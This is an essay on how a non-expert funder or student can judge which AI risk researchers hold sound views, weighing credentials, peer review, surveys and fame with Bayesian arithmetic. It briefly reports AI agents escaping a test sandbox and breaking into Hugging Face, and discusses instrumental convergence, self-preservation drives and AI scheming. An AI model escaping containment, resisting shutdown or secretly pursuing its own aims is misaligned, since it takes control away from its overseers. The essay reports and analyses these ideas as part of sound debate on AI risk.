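# How to tell which AI risk researchers have sound views

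## Why it is hard to tell who is right about AI risk

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, for instance by killing most people or permanently taking control of the future away from humans. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and security specialists all study this risk, and they disagree widely about how likely it is. Some think that building machines more capable than people would probably lead to catastrophe. Others think catastrophe is so unlikely that it should hardly affect policy, and a few think the question is too vague to answer with a number. They also disagree about when transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes society) will arrive. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Finding research influences*, a blog post about choosing whom to learn from in AI safety, says estimates range from a few years to a century.

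Most people who have to make decisions about AI risk cannot fully check the arguments, so they choose which people to believe. They rely on signals, meaning anything observable about a person that might indicate how sound their views are, such as a doctorate, a large following, a record of good forecasts, or the respect of colleagues.

A foundation officer with one grant to give may have to choose between two AI risk researchers. The first puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years at one in two and wants money for work on controlling systems that resist correction. The second puts it at one in a thousand and wants to study the everyday failures of AI products. Both have doctorates and publish, and each has read the other's work and can calmly explain what they think is wrong with it. The officer trained in public health and has two weeks to decide. A student choosing between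 the same two people as supervisors faces much the same problem, with several years of work at stake instead of someone else's money.

### Three qualities that people run together

Which researcher is "better" depends partly on what the officer is looking for. The officer might want accurate probabilities. A researcher has these if the events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, which is called calibration, and if she revises her probabilities when the evidence changes. The officer might instead want original ideas, such as a new concept, argument or experiment that other people can work with. Or the officer might care most about practical judgement, the ability to see which grant or law would help while the big question is still unresolved.

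A researcher can easily be good at producing ideas, estimating risk or deciding what to do about it without being good at the other two. Someone can invent the idea that occupies a field for a decade and attach an absurd probability to it, while a colleague with excellent estimates never contributes an original idea. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann describes the limiting case, a person who is highly reliable about a subject because he suspends judgement on nearly all of it. Nobody would call him an expert. A person can also estimate the danger well and then fund a project that increases it.

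Dahlgren is a useful example because the post is open about its selection criteria. Dahlgren credits three researchers with unusual conceptual clarity and says they raise good questions, but does not endorse all their views. For Dahlgren, an influence has to change how one thinks, so true statements alone do not qualify. Dahlgren suggests asking whether the work comes to mind in the shower, and whether one returns to it after some months and still finds that it makes sense. These seem like good tests for a student looking for a research direction. But they measure how thought-provoking the work is, and a false idea can come to mind in the shower as easily as a true one. An officer who wants to know whether the chance is one in two or one in a thousand should give them little weight.

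From here on, "sound views" means views that are well calibrated and well reasoned given the evidence available at the time, whether or not they are popular or original. For example, a forecaster who gave rain a 20% chance may still have had sound views if it rained.

### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the officer's predicament its standard form in *Experts*. A novice, in his sense, has no opinions on the disputed subject, or none that he trusts enough to use. Two people who claim expertise tell him incompatible things. Goldman asks whether he can have good reason to believe one over the other while remaining a novice. Goldman deliberately excludes the option of learning the subject, since people often lack the time, money or ability to do so.

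The problem differs from the one that experts face when they size each other up. A physicist can compare a colleague's answers with her own, and then use the colleagues who pass to assess people further off. The novice has nothing to compare with. Goldman likens him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. The question is whether anything similar exists for intellectual witnesses, and Goldman lists five places to look:

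- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by people who know who is good in the field, including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and other credentials;
- the interests and biases that each expert brings to the question;
- the experts' track records, meaning how their past answers turned out.

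He thinks track records may be the best of these sources for a novice. He adds that counting the experts on each side can mislead when some have copied their views from others, and that a practised debater can seem more knowledgeable than they are. He describes the novice's overall prospects as "decidedly mixed".

Interests are often the easiest of the five for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid. In the officer's case, both applicants have something at stake. Suppose the sceptic consults for an AI company. The worried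 researcher has built a career on the danger being real, and her next grant depends on other people thinking so too. Goldman grants that comparing experts' interests is of little use when both have compromising ones. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, such as overstating its evidence to outsiders when money is scarce, because a novice will hardly be able to detect it. Dahlgren believes that something like this happens in AI safety, and that many people exaggerate the risks to influence policy-makers. It is just as easy to suspect that people who profit from AI play the risks down. Even a lack of compromising interests settles little, since, as Grundmann points out, people with no expertise can be honest and impartial.

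Grundmann also separates two tasks that the officer could easily confuse: telling a real expert from a false or overconfident one, and telling which of two real experts is better. In cardiology, the first task is mostly done before the patient sees a doctor. But it is an open question whether anybody is an expert in the full sense on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Goldman counts someone as an expert in a weak sense if she knows the evidence and what the leading people make of it, and in a strong sense if she also has many true answers to the main questions. Both applicants are clearly experts in the weak sense, but at least one of them is badly wrong on the main question.

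### Why AI risk is a hard case

Goldman is hopeful about track records because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become one that anybody can assess later. In his example, only an astronomer can now predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether she was right. Similarly, a customer who couldn't have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can see that it runs again after a repair.

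The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe does poorly on this test, because nobody has observed the outcome and its absence so far is weak evidence. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between the officer's two applicants, and the worried one gave a 5% chance of catastrophe in the first five years. She therefore gave five quiet years a 95% chance, while the sceptic gave them nearly 100%. If those years do pass quietly, the observer's confidence in the sceptic should rise from 50% to about 51%. Thirty quiet years would raise it to about 67%. A catastrophe would favour the worried researcher by 500 to 1, but the foundation might not survive to act on that evidence. Quiet years would also count against her if governments listened to her and took precautions that worked.

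Slow feedback also deprives researchers of the usual way people learn good judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. Kahneman and Klein wrote the paper together, though they came from rival schools of psychology. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the failures of intuitive judgement and Klein on its successes, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen enough fires to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders cannot get such cues from public information, because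 the price would already reflect any information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasting also fails to meet the conditions, and the paper cites a study in which experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

These conditions give little reason to trust a researcher's gut feeling about AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen a civilisation build machines smarter than itself, let alone seen it happen often enough to learn the warning signs. The feeling may still be strong. Kahneman and Klein stress that people cannot tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill, and that confidence often depends more on how consistent someone's information is than on how good it is. Kahneman had learned this in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could see how each would turn out, and he still felt sure after the training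 school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Someone on either side of the AI dispute whose assumptions all fit together could easily feel the same unfounded confidence.

This does not rule out either applicant. The two conditions apply to intuition, which the paper treats as the recognition of familiar patterns, and a researcher can also reason from stated premises. How much that helps is debatable, because at some point she has to rely on intuition to judge whether the premises are plausible.

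It would also be a mistake to dismiss all of a researcher's judgement because part of it lacks support. Professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise" and consider normal. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Someone who has trained hundreds of neural networks may well be good at sensing when a training run is about to fail, because she finds out within hours or days whether she was right. She has had no such feedback on her sense of how governments will behave in twenty years, but the officer will hear both judgements in the same conversation and in the same tone.

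The problem is worse because the subject spans several disciplines. An estimate of catastrophe depends on how fast AI systems improve, whether training gives them the aims their makers intended, how companies and states behave under competition, and how well people could defend themselves. Each of these has its own specialists, and hardly anyone is strong in all of them. The field is also young, so an outsider cannot rely on the established practices of a mature science. Grundmann himself advises laypeople to trust science, when it works properly, to identify people who are at least minimally competent, and then to follow the consensus among them. For AI risk, the officer would first have to decide which science to trust, and on many of the central questions, as Dahlgren says, there is no consensus to follow.

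### Cognitive islands

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes an extreme case of these difficulties. A cognitive island is a domain where one needs expertise to recognise expertise. It is subtle, meaning that it has no test whose result an outsider can read, and isolated, meaning that it has no link to a neighbouring domain with such a test. Car repair is not subtle, because anyone can see whether the car starts. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that a reactor works, which gives outsiders an indirect reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely islands, and does not discuss AI.

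AI risk seems to be what Nguyen calls a swamp, a near-island where tests exist but are obscure or hard to apply. He suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example. Machine learning as a whole is not an island, because people can see whether its products do what their makers promised. But working products don't support anyone's view of catastrophe in the way that working reactors support physics. Engineers don't rely on an estimate of catastrophe when they build a chatbot, and the chatbot would work equally well whichever researcher was right. Some related claims are easier to check, such as what the next generation of systems will be able to do, or whether a safety method holds up in an experiment.

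A complete novice on an island is helpless, but Nguyen argues that expert advice there can still help people who already know something, as most people who want advice do. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that I had not thought of, and on reflection I find each one better than my own, I have a reason to think she understands the subject better than I do, even though I am the judge. This works only if my judgement was roughly right to begin with. Someone who starts out badly wrong will choose advisers who seem wise to him, and they will make his judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he insists that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. He imagines free-market economists who count the agreement of fellow libertarians as confirmation and dismiss Marxists as badly misguided, while the Marxists do the same to them.

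Dahlgren advises people looking for good thinkers to decide which questions matter to them, then ask people they find sensible what to read. The second step seems hard to avoid, but it can create an echo chamber. Two foundation officers with opposite hunches about AI could both follow this advice conscientiously and each end up with a nearly unanimous panel of advisers. They would also struggle to agree on a referee. Nguyen argues that no credential on an island can be acceptable to all parties, because people with different starting views will rank the candidates differently.

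### The king and the dairy farmer

In his essay *What Money Cannot Buy*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes, "When non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise." In his example, Jeff Bezos could probably spend a billion dollars in some way that would cure cancer within five years, but he does not know what that way is. If somebody does know, Bezos cannot pick that person out from the thousands who claim to know, many of them sincerely.

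Wentworth's historical case comes from 1774, when smallpox was spreading through England and the rest of Europe. Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer in Dorset, had once caught cowpox, a mild disease that people pick up from milking infected cows and that dairy farmers knew protected against smallpox. His wife and two children had never had cowpox, so he took them to a farm with an infected cow, scratched their arms and rubbed pus from the animal into the scratches. They were slightly ill for a few days and never caught smallpox. Some twenty years later, Edward Jenner made the technique famous as vaccination. Louis XV of France, who had the most respected doctors in Europe, died of smallpox in May 1774. If he had offered a fortune for a method of protection, Jesty would have been one of many people claiming to have one, alongside faith healers and sellers of useless cures. The king had no way to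 tell Jesty from the rest, and his doctors would probably have advised against Jesty's method.

Hindsight makes Jesty's evidence look a little stronger than it was. In 1774 he had country lore and three people who had not fallen ill, so a king could reasonably want more evidence before being inoculated. The claim was easy to test by giving cowpox to some volunteers, waiting for the next wave of smallpox, and counting how many fell ill, but the king lacked the time and the idea of running such a trial. The officer with two applicants knows about trials but cannot use one here, because a trial of an AI catastrophe would not leave everyone free to study the results.

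Wentworth concludes that we cannot outsource knowledge and have to understand things ourselves. This is sound advice for the student, and even partial success would help, since according to Nguyen a partial expert can make some use of better ones. The officer has only two weeks, so he is left to read the signals he has and be realistic about how much he can learn from each.

### How much one signal can tell

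Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the question exact. Suppose that 10% of the people who speak on AI risk have sound views. Suppose that some signal, perhaps a kind of credential, appears in 60% of the people with sound views and in 30% of the others. These figures are invented for the example. The rule gives the chance that a person who shows the signal has sound views:

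P(sound | signal) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

Suppose 100 of 1,000 speakers have sound views, and 60 of those 100 show the signal. Of the other 900, 270 also show it. The officer who selects everyone with the signal then has 330 people, 60 of whom have sound views.

The signal's likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, which means the signal is twice as common among people with sound views as among people without them. A quicker way to get the same 18% is to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) by this ratio, which gives 2 to 9. Even with the signal, there is still more than a four in five chance that the person's views are unsound. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% would take a ratio of 9. The absence of the signal is mild evidence against a person, lowering the chance from 10% to about 6%.

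Several weak signals can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Two such signals with a ratio of 2 each raise the chance to 31%, three to 47% and four to 64%. A second signal that only repeats the first has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the officer's estimate at 18%. This happens, for example, when a prize committee chooses someone because they already hold a famous post.

Grundmann's two tasks need separate answers, as the same numbers show. Suppose the worried applicant shows the signal, the sceptic does not, and the two are independent draws from the crowd. If the officer knew that exactly one of them had sound views, the odds would favour the worried one by 3.5 to 1, which is a decent basis for a grant. But he does not know that, and with only one speaker in ten sound to begin with, the chance that neither of them is sound is about 77%. He may have found the better of the two and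 still have no good reason to adopt her probability as his own.

The answer then depends on the ratios, which are hard to measure. Measuring one requires people already known to be sound or unsound, so that someone can count how many in each group show the signal. Weather forecasting provides such groups every day, but there are none for AI catastrophe. Any figure therefore has to come from other fields, or from smaller, nearer-term questions about AI on which researchers have already turned out right or wrong. In both cases, someone has to argue that the figure also applies to AI catastrophe.

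## What credentials and peer review show

Credentials are the easiest signal to check. Within minutes, the foundation officer can find out whether an applicant has a doctorate, where she works and which prizes she has won. Her list of publications is nearly as easy to find, and it shows which of her papers have passed peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In both cases, the officer is relying on the judgement of people who know the field. How much this helps him depends on what question those people were answering.

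### From building AI to judging its dangers

A doctorate in machine learning shows that a few examiners found a researcher's work original and competent. A post at a university or an AI company shows that an employer preferred her to other candidates, and a prize usually honours work she did years earlier. In AI, these judgements mostly concern skill at building systems or analysing how they work. Outsiders can see that the products work, so they have good reason to trust these judgements.

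In some professions, being good at the work is strong evidence of being a good judge of catastrophe. A structural engineer who designs bridges is also a good person to ask whether one will collapse, because bridges have collapsed before and her training covered why. The evidence is weaker in AI, because a researcher who is good with today's systems may, like Kahneman and Klein's auditors, be much weaker at the other judgements involved in assessing catastrophe.

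### One prize, three winners

Researchers with the same credential can still disagree widely about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. In late 2026, Hinton and Bengio are warning of catastrophe and LeCun is not.

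Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize in physics, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. He says he is pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In October, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Bengio had already said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, 2026, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*). In late November, he was still warning of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

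LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge. He also said that, outside mathematics and software, today's systems mostly reproduce existing human knowledge.

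The three men cannot all have sound estimates, since 10% to 20% is very far from zero. Their dispute over a recent event suggests why the prize does not settle who is right. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton says that people used to dismiss the idea of rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, and that it has now happened. LeCun replies that the agents did what they had been told to do, inside badly designed sandboxes, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right that better engineers could have prevented the break-in. But whether AI companies will prevent the next one depends on how organisations behave under pressure, and the Turing jury did not assess anyone's understanding of that.

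One of LeCun's own claims is a reason not to trust builders on safety. He told Forlini that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Those companies employ some of the world's most accomplished AI engineers. If he is right, skill at building AI does not reliably carry over to the related skill of containing it, and it should carry over even less to forecasting its effects on civilisation.

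Hinton and Bengio's two-to-one majority over LeCun is no better a guide than the opinion of a single laureate. Suppose the officer starts out undecided, and each laureate independently has a 60% chance of being on the right side. The odds in favour of the majority are then (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) to (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance. This matches the figure for one laureate because LeCun cancels out one of the other two. Even 60% is too high, since all three come from the same small research tradition and are not independent.

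Laureates also take views from other people. In November, Hinton passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Hinton heard Christiano say at conferences in Toronto that AI might take over within 18 months, found this terrifying, and planned to tell a group of government leaders. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. It seems sensible for Hinton to listen to someone who has specialised in the problem. But a minister might give the warning more weight because it came from a Nobel laureate, even though Hinton's prize isn't evidence for Christiano's estimate.

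Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made this point more bluntly about Hinton's own figure of 10%. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang makes his money from AI, but he is right that no experiment produced the figure. Hinton doesn't claim otherwise, and answers that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. Hinton's answer applies equally to Huang's claim that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030.

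### Do the experts know the arguments?

Severin Field, who was on an AI research fellowship in Cambridge, asked a wider group of people with technical credentials what they believed and what they had read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 of them, about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the fellowship's own safety researchers, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since respondents could qualify with graduate coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience.

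Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field found these two clusters of beliefs by correlating answers, which does not show that experts divide neatly into two camps, and many respondents may hold beliefs from both.

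The table gives each group's average agreement, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The averages for safety researchers are based on about ten people at most.

| Statement in the survey by Field | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
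| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field stresses in the abstract that 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%). This doesn't show a clear consensus, because 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, evidently seeing no contradiction between them.

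The survey also covered familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable system the same intermediate goals. A system designed to prove theorems and one designed to sell shoes can both do more with extra money and computers, and neither can do anything once switched off. Both would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody gave them those aims. Much of the case for expecting catastrophe relies on this argument. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had at most heard the name.

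This is still a low level of knowledge, but a vocabulary test can understate what people know. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some must have accepted roughly this idea without knowing the term. And 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of their own field.

Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. If so, the officer should discount the opinions of distinguished engineers who have never looked into AI risk.

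But the same pattern would appear if only people already inclined to worry studied AI risk. People who can explain the doctrine of the Trinity are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but few atheists would take this as evidence that they had misjudged Christianity. Field's sample includes a handful of safety researchers who chose their career partly because of these arguments, and they could account for much of the link. The link is also weak, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other.

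Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about the risks changes people's views. Respondents read a short text, chosen at random from four, and then rated the nine statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the view that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people were still taking part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Ignorance of the arguments cannot explain every sceptic's view, though, since LeCun has been answering them in public since at least 2023.

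My own reading would be out of place in a survey this small; what it does establish is narrower.

Someone can earn a machine learning credential without considering the arguments about catastrophe. People who work in AI safety have considered them, but people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to seek those jobs. The officer therefore has no credential that both applicants would accept as neutral.

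### How consistently reviewers choose

Peer review might do better, because reviewers judge a particular piece of work rather than a whole person. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how far reviewers agree, by giving the same papers to two independent committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the selection in 2014, did this with 166 submissions and later analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees accepted 22 of the papers and both rejected 101, but they split on the other 43, or 26%. A paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 18% for a paper that one committee rejected.

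If the committees had drawn the same number of papers by lot, they would have split on about 39% of them, so the reviewers were clearly responding to something in the papers. Still, luck decided a large part of the conference programme. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown several times larger, and Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees split on 23% of 882 papers, and again different reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers with others.

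Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had since cited the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation among them harder to find. Still, the conclusion fits the split decisions. The officer can infer from a NeurIPS paper that the work is probably not bad, but a count of such papers is a poor basis for ranking two people who both publish there.

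### When reviewers know the author

Reviewers who can see an author's name may let it influence their judgement of the paper. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference on web search and data mining in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017). Each of about 500 submissions had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors and for papers from top universities, and by about 2.1 for papers from top companies. A factor of 2.1 would raise a 30% chance of a favourable review to 47%.

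The effect was larger in *Nobel and novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber, Sabiou Inoua, Rudolf Kerschbamer and colleagues. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. All the reviewers read the same text. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's. The study used one paper in one field, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

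A reviewer could defend some of this, since a good researcher's next paper is more likely to be good. But the officer already knows that the applicant is a famous professor. If that helped her papers get accepted, he counts the same fact twice when he adds her publications to her title. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, which should help, but it can't hide them completely because researchers often post papers online first. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

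### Writing that never meets a reviewer

Much of the writing on AI risk is not peer reviewed. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, gives several reasons. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long wait for someone who expects AI to overtake humans within two years. Reviewing is also unpaid and difficult, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit to the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to submit.

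According to Krueger, most academics regarded work on catastrophic AI risk as "very fringe" until quite recently. A researcher who wrote about it ten years ago might have had trouble finding a sympathetic reviewer, however good her work was. Many people in the field also skip review by choice, so the officer should hardly count a short list of reviewed papers against a researcher.

Instead, many of them post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in rationality and AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Discussion there is fast and often detailed. Writers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on AI alignment professionally. This is a kind of peer review, but the peers largely share a set of assumptions. Krueger reports that some established academics think the forum's users are confident about things they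 don't understand. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the academics are seeing real errors or reacting to an unfamiliar style.

The separation causes problems regardless of who is right about catastrophe. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream venues. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, repeat the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. They point out that most of the papers were written by a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected dangerous AI. Such a group would benefit from hostile reviewers because they would not want the results to be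 true.

AI companies review their employees' papers before release, but often for reasons other than quality. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was correct. According to another account from inside the company, claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. The officer should be careful about treating a company's approval as a check on quality.

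### What a cheap screen can do

The strongest argument for credentials is that they screen out many incompetent people with little effort. Anyone can publish an opinion on AI risk, and many people do without knowing how a neural network learns. An officer who has two weeks to review 1,000 applications cannot read them all carefully, and selecting applicants with doctorates is a reasonable way to narrow them down.

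A made-up example shows how much this can help him. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 applicants are incompetent, 300 are competent but have unsound views on AI risk, and 100 have sound views. Suppose also that 5% of the incompetent applicants and 60% of the others have a relevant doctorate. If the officer keeps only applicants with doctorates, he is left with 30 who are incompetent, 180 who are competent but have unsound views, and 60 who have sound views. The share with sound views rises from 10% to 22%, which is worth a few hours' work. A stricter test of competence would add very little. Even a perfect one would leave three competent people with unsound views for every person with sound views, so the share could not exceed 25%.

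The people who remain can still make errors that their examiners didn't look for. They may be brilliant engineers with naive ideas about politics, or they may have dismissed an argument about AI risk after hearing a caricature of it. They may also share a mistake with the whole community that trained them, including their examiners. The officer's two applicants both have doctorates, so this screen can't help him any further.

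It would also have excluded 40 of the 100 people with sound views. Benjamin Jesty, the farmer who protected his family from smallpox, would have failed a test of medical credentials. In the 2000s, a funder who required a university post would have turned away Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed much of the early thinking on AI alignment at an institute he had founded. Many prominent safety researchers credit his writing with drawing them into the field. This shows that he was influential but not whether he is right, and a funder who never read his work could not have judged that.

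## What fame, citations and attention show

Fame is even quicker to check than a doctorate. The foundation officer can search for an applicant's name and see how many people follow her, how often journalists quote her and how many papers cite hers. But while the few examiners who granted her credentials at least read her work, most of the thousands of people who made her famous never tested her on anything, and many noticed her because others already had.

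### How a researcher becomes known

To attract attention, a researcher first has to produce something that strangers can see. Someone who tests unreleased models inside a company, or briefs ministers in private, may do careful work for years without publishing any of it, while a prolific blogger publishes every week. Language models have made fluent text even easier to produce.

To become famous, a researcher needs someone with an audience to feature her. An editor needs a headline, a podcast host needs two hours of good talk, and a social media feed promotes whatever people react to. She can provide all of these without being right. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring how well experts predict, advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident.

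Attention then brings more attention. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern among scientists and named it the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers tend to credit the famous one, who then becomes more famous. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance paper found the same effect in peer review.

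This cumulative advantage can create a large gap between people of equal merit. Suppose two equally good researchers have each appeared on one podcast, and hosts then issue 100 more invitations, choosing between the two in proportion to their past appearances. Each has an even chance of getting the first invitation. Whoever gets it has two appearances to the other's one, and so has a two-thirds chance of getting the next. Every split of the 100 invitations is equally likely, and about half the time one researcher gets at least 75. If each host tossed a fair coin instead, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries. An officer who compared the two afterwards would see one well-known researcher and one obscure one, and would probably look for a reason for the difference.

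### A simple model of attention

Luck aside, people pay attention to a researcher partly because her work is good and partly because her claims are startling. Suppose that attention is the sum of quality and extremity, where extremity means how far her claims lie from what the audience expects. Suppose also that quality and extremity are independent and vary equally. The correlation between attention and quality is then

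1 / √(1² + 1²) ≈ 0.71

Half of the variation in attention comes from quality (0.71 squared is 0.5). If extremity counts double, it contributes four times as much variation as quality does, and the correlation falls to

1 / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45

Only a fifth of the variation in attention then comes from quality.

Among famous researchers, quality and extremity can be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the whole population. Suppose we score the quality of each researcher's work and the extremity of her claims from 0 to 10, and she becomes famous if her total is at least 15. A researcher with a 6 for quality needs at least a 9 for extremity, whereas one with a 10 for quality needs only a 5. So the famous researchers with moderate claims all do excellent work, and those with mediocre work all make extreme claims, because the cutoff excludes everyone who is both mediocre and moderate.

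If quality and extremity follow bell curves and count equally towards attention, they have a strong negative correlation, about −0.82, among the top 1% by attention. Attention is also a poor guide to quality within this group, since the correlation between them drops from 0.71 overall to about 0.30. An officer choosing between two equally famous people should therefore lean towards the less startling one, even if startling claims are no less likely to be true in general.

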